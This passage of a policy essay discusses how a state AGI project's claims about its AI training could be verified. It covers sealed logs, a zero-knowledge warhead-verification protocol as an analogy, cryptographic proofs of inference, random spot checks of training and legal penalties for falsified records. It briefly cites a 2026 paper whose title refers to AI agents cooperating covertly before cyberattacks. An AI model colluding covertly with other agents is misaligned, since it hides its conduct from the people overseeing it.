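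Commitments are more useful when they are frequent. If a project seals its computer logs every day, it has to make any false entries before it knows which ones it will need. To hide a training run in March, it would have to falsify the logs in March and keep them consistent with electricity and staffing records sealed the same week. The inspector should hold a copy of every sealed file so that the project can't avoid embarrassment by losing one.

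### Proof without disclosure

A more ambitious idea comes from arms control, where inspectors have to measure an object awaiting dismantlement to confirm that it is a real warhead, but the measurements could reveal its design. Older proposals relied on an *information barrier*, a device that takes the measurements and displays only a pass or a fail. However, the device might leak secrets to the inspectors, or the host country might have rigged it.

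A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. The cryptographers Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff developed the concept in the 1980s (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015). Glaser, Barak and Goldston turned it into a physical procedure in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). In a companion paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, they argue that information barriers make inspections more complex and harder to certify, so their method relies on such barriers as little as possible.

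The host and the inspector start with a reference warhead that both accept as genuine and a second item to test. Slides by Glaser (2015) set out the steps:

1. The host secretly loads two arrays of neutron detectors with a "negative" of the reference warhead. Where the warhead would let many neutrons through, the detectors start with a low count, and where it would block them, with a high one.
2. The inspector picks at random which array goes behind which object.
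3. A beam of neutrons passes through each object and adds to the counts.
4. The inspector reads the totals. If the object matches the negative, every detector shows about the same number.

Suppose that number is 5,000, the maximum in Glaser's simulations. At a point where a genuine warhead lets 1,200 neutrons through, the host loads 3,800. A genuine warhead then brings the total to 5,000, give or take about 70 for random variation. A fake that lets 2,000 through brings it to 5,800, which is too high to be random variation. If the warhead is genuine, the inspector sees a blank picture and learns nothing about the design.

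A dishonest host could load one array with the negative of the fake. This works only if the inspector happens to put that array behind the fake, because it would produce the wrong totals behind the reference warhead. The inspector therefore has a 50% chance of catching the host in one round and a 1 − (1/2)^*n* chance after *n* rounds, or about 97% after five.

The procedure only shows that an item matches the reference warhead. If the reference is a fake, even a perfect match does not show that the item is real. Inspectors could reduce this risk by taking the reference from a missile on active duty, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. There is no obvious equivalent for AI, because two accurately reported training runs need not resemble each other.

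### How far this works for AI training

For AI, the proof would be mathematical and would keep the model's weights secret. A project would publish a fingerprint of the weights, then prove that the model with that fingerprint had reached a certain test score, or that a training run had used a certain amount of compute.

So far, research has concentrated on proving that a particular model produced a particular answer. Even this takes a lot of computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the overhead of existing proof systems as prohibitive for large models and proposes a lighter kind of proof. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a survey of published speeds by the company noze, cites a 2025 preprint that gives a proving time of 150 seconds per token on one processor core for an 8-billion-parameter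 version of Llama 3. In August 2026 the startup Attestable announced that it had made such proofs practical.

Proving a whole training run would take far more computation. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. If each token took 150 seconds to prove, a million processor cores would need about 71 years to cover just the model's predictions, which make up roughly a third of the arithmetic. Better hardware and proofs that handle many tokens together would greatly reduce that time, but a state's model would also be far larger than 8 billion parameters.

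*ZKPROV* (2025) describes a method that ties a model's answers to an approved set of training data without revealing the data. To save work, the method does not prove the training computation itself. A project could therefore use something like it to show that an approved body had authorized its data, but not to prove how much compute the training took.

Spot checks would take less computation. The project could save copies of the model throughout training and publish a fingerprint of each. A cleared inspector would later pick some stretches of training at random, rerun them on an isolated computer and check whether each led from one saved copy to the next. If 1% of the stretches were false, checking 300 would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The inspector would see secrets, so this isn't zero-knowledge, but the public would have to trust only that the inspector had done the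 checks honestly.

Neither proofs nor spot checks can show that the project didn't carry out another, larger run elsewhere, but physical estimates can help. If the runs and experiments the inspector has verified account for 90% of what the project's known buildings could compute, a hidden run at those sites could have used at most the remaining 10%.

### Plainer safeguards

Most of the misleading figures in this history could have been prevented without cryptography. Published definitions, for example, let readers make sense of the FBI's changing search counts, but governments don't always publish their definitions. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of advanced AI but decided not to release it. If a state AGI project reported that its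 model had passed an evaluation under secret rules, the public would learn almost nothing.

A project that changes a definition should say so at the start of its statement and give one year's figure under both the old and the new rules. Anthropic partly does this, opening its August report with a list of changes to its safety policy, including new thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Corrections to earlier years should be equally prominent. The blogger's guide to the report describes a "quiet retroactive downgrade" of one weapons rating after Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its automated screening.

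Penalties matter most for false entries, which fingerprints can't detect. Knowingly lying to Congress is already a federal crime, but a figure in a press release may not count as a statement to Congress, so the law should require the project to submit its yearly statement to Congress too. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring such a charge, and in Clapper's case that period ran out in 2018 without one. If a project's sealed records stayed secret for ten years, an official who had falsified them could no longer be charged by the time anyone could read them. The five years should therefore start when the records are unsealed, and staff who report a false entry to the inspector before then should have legal protection.
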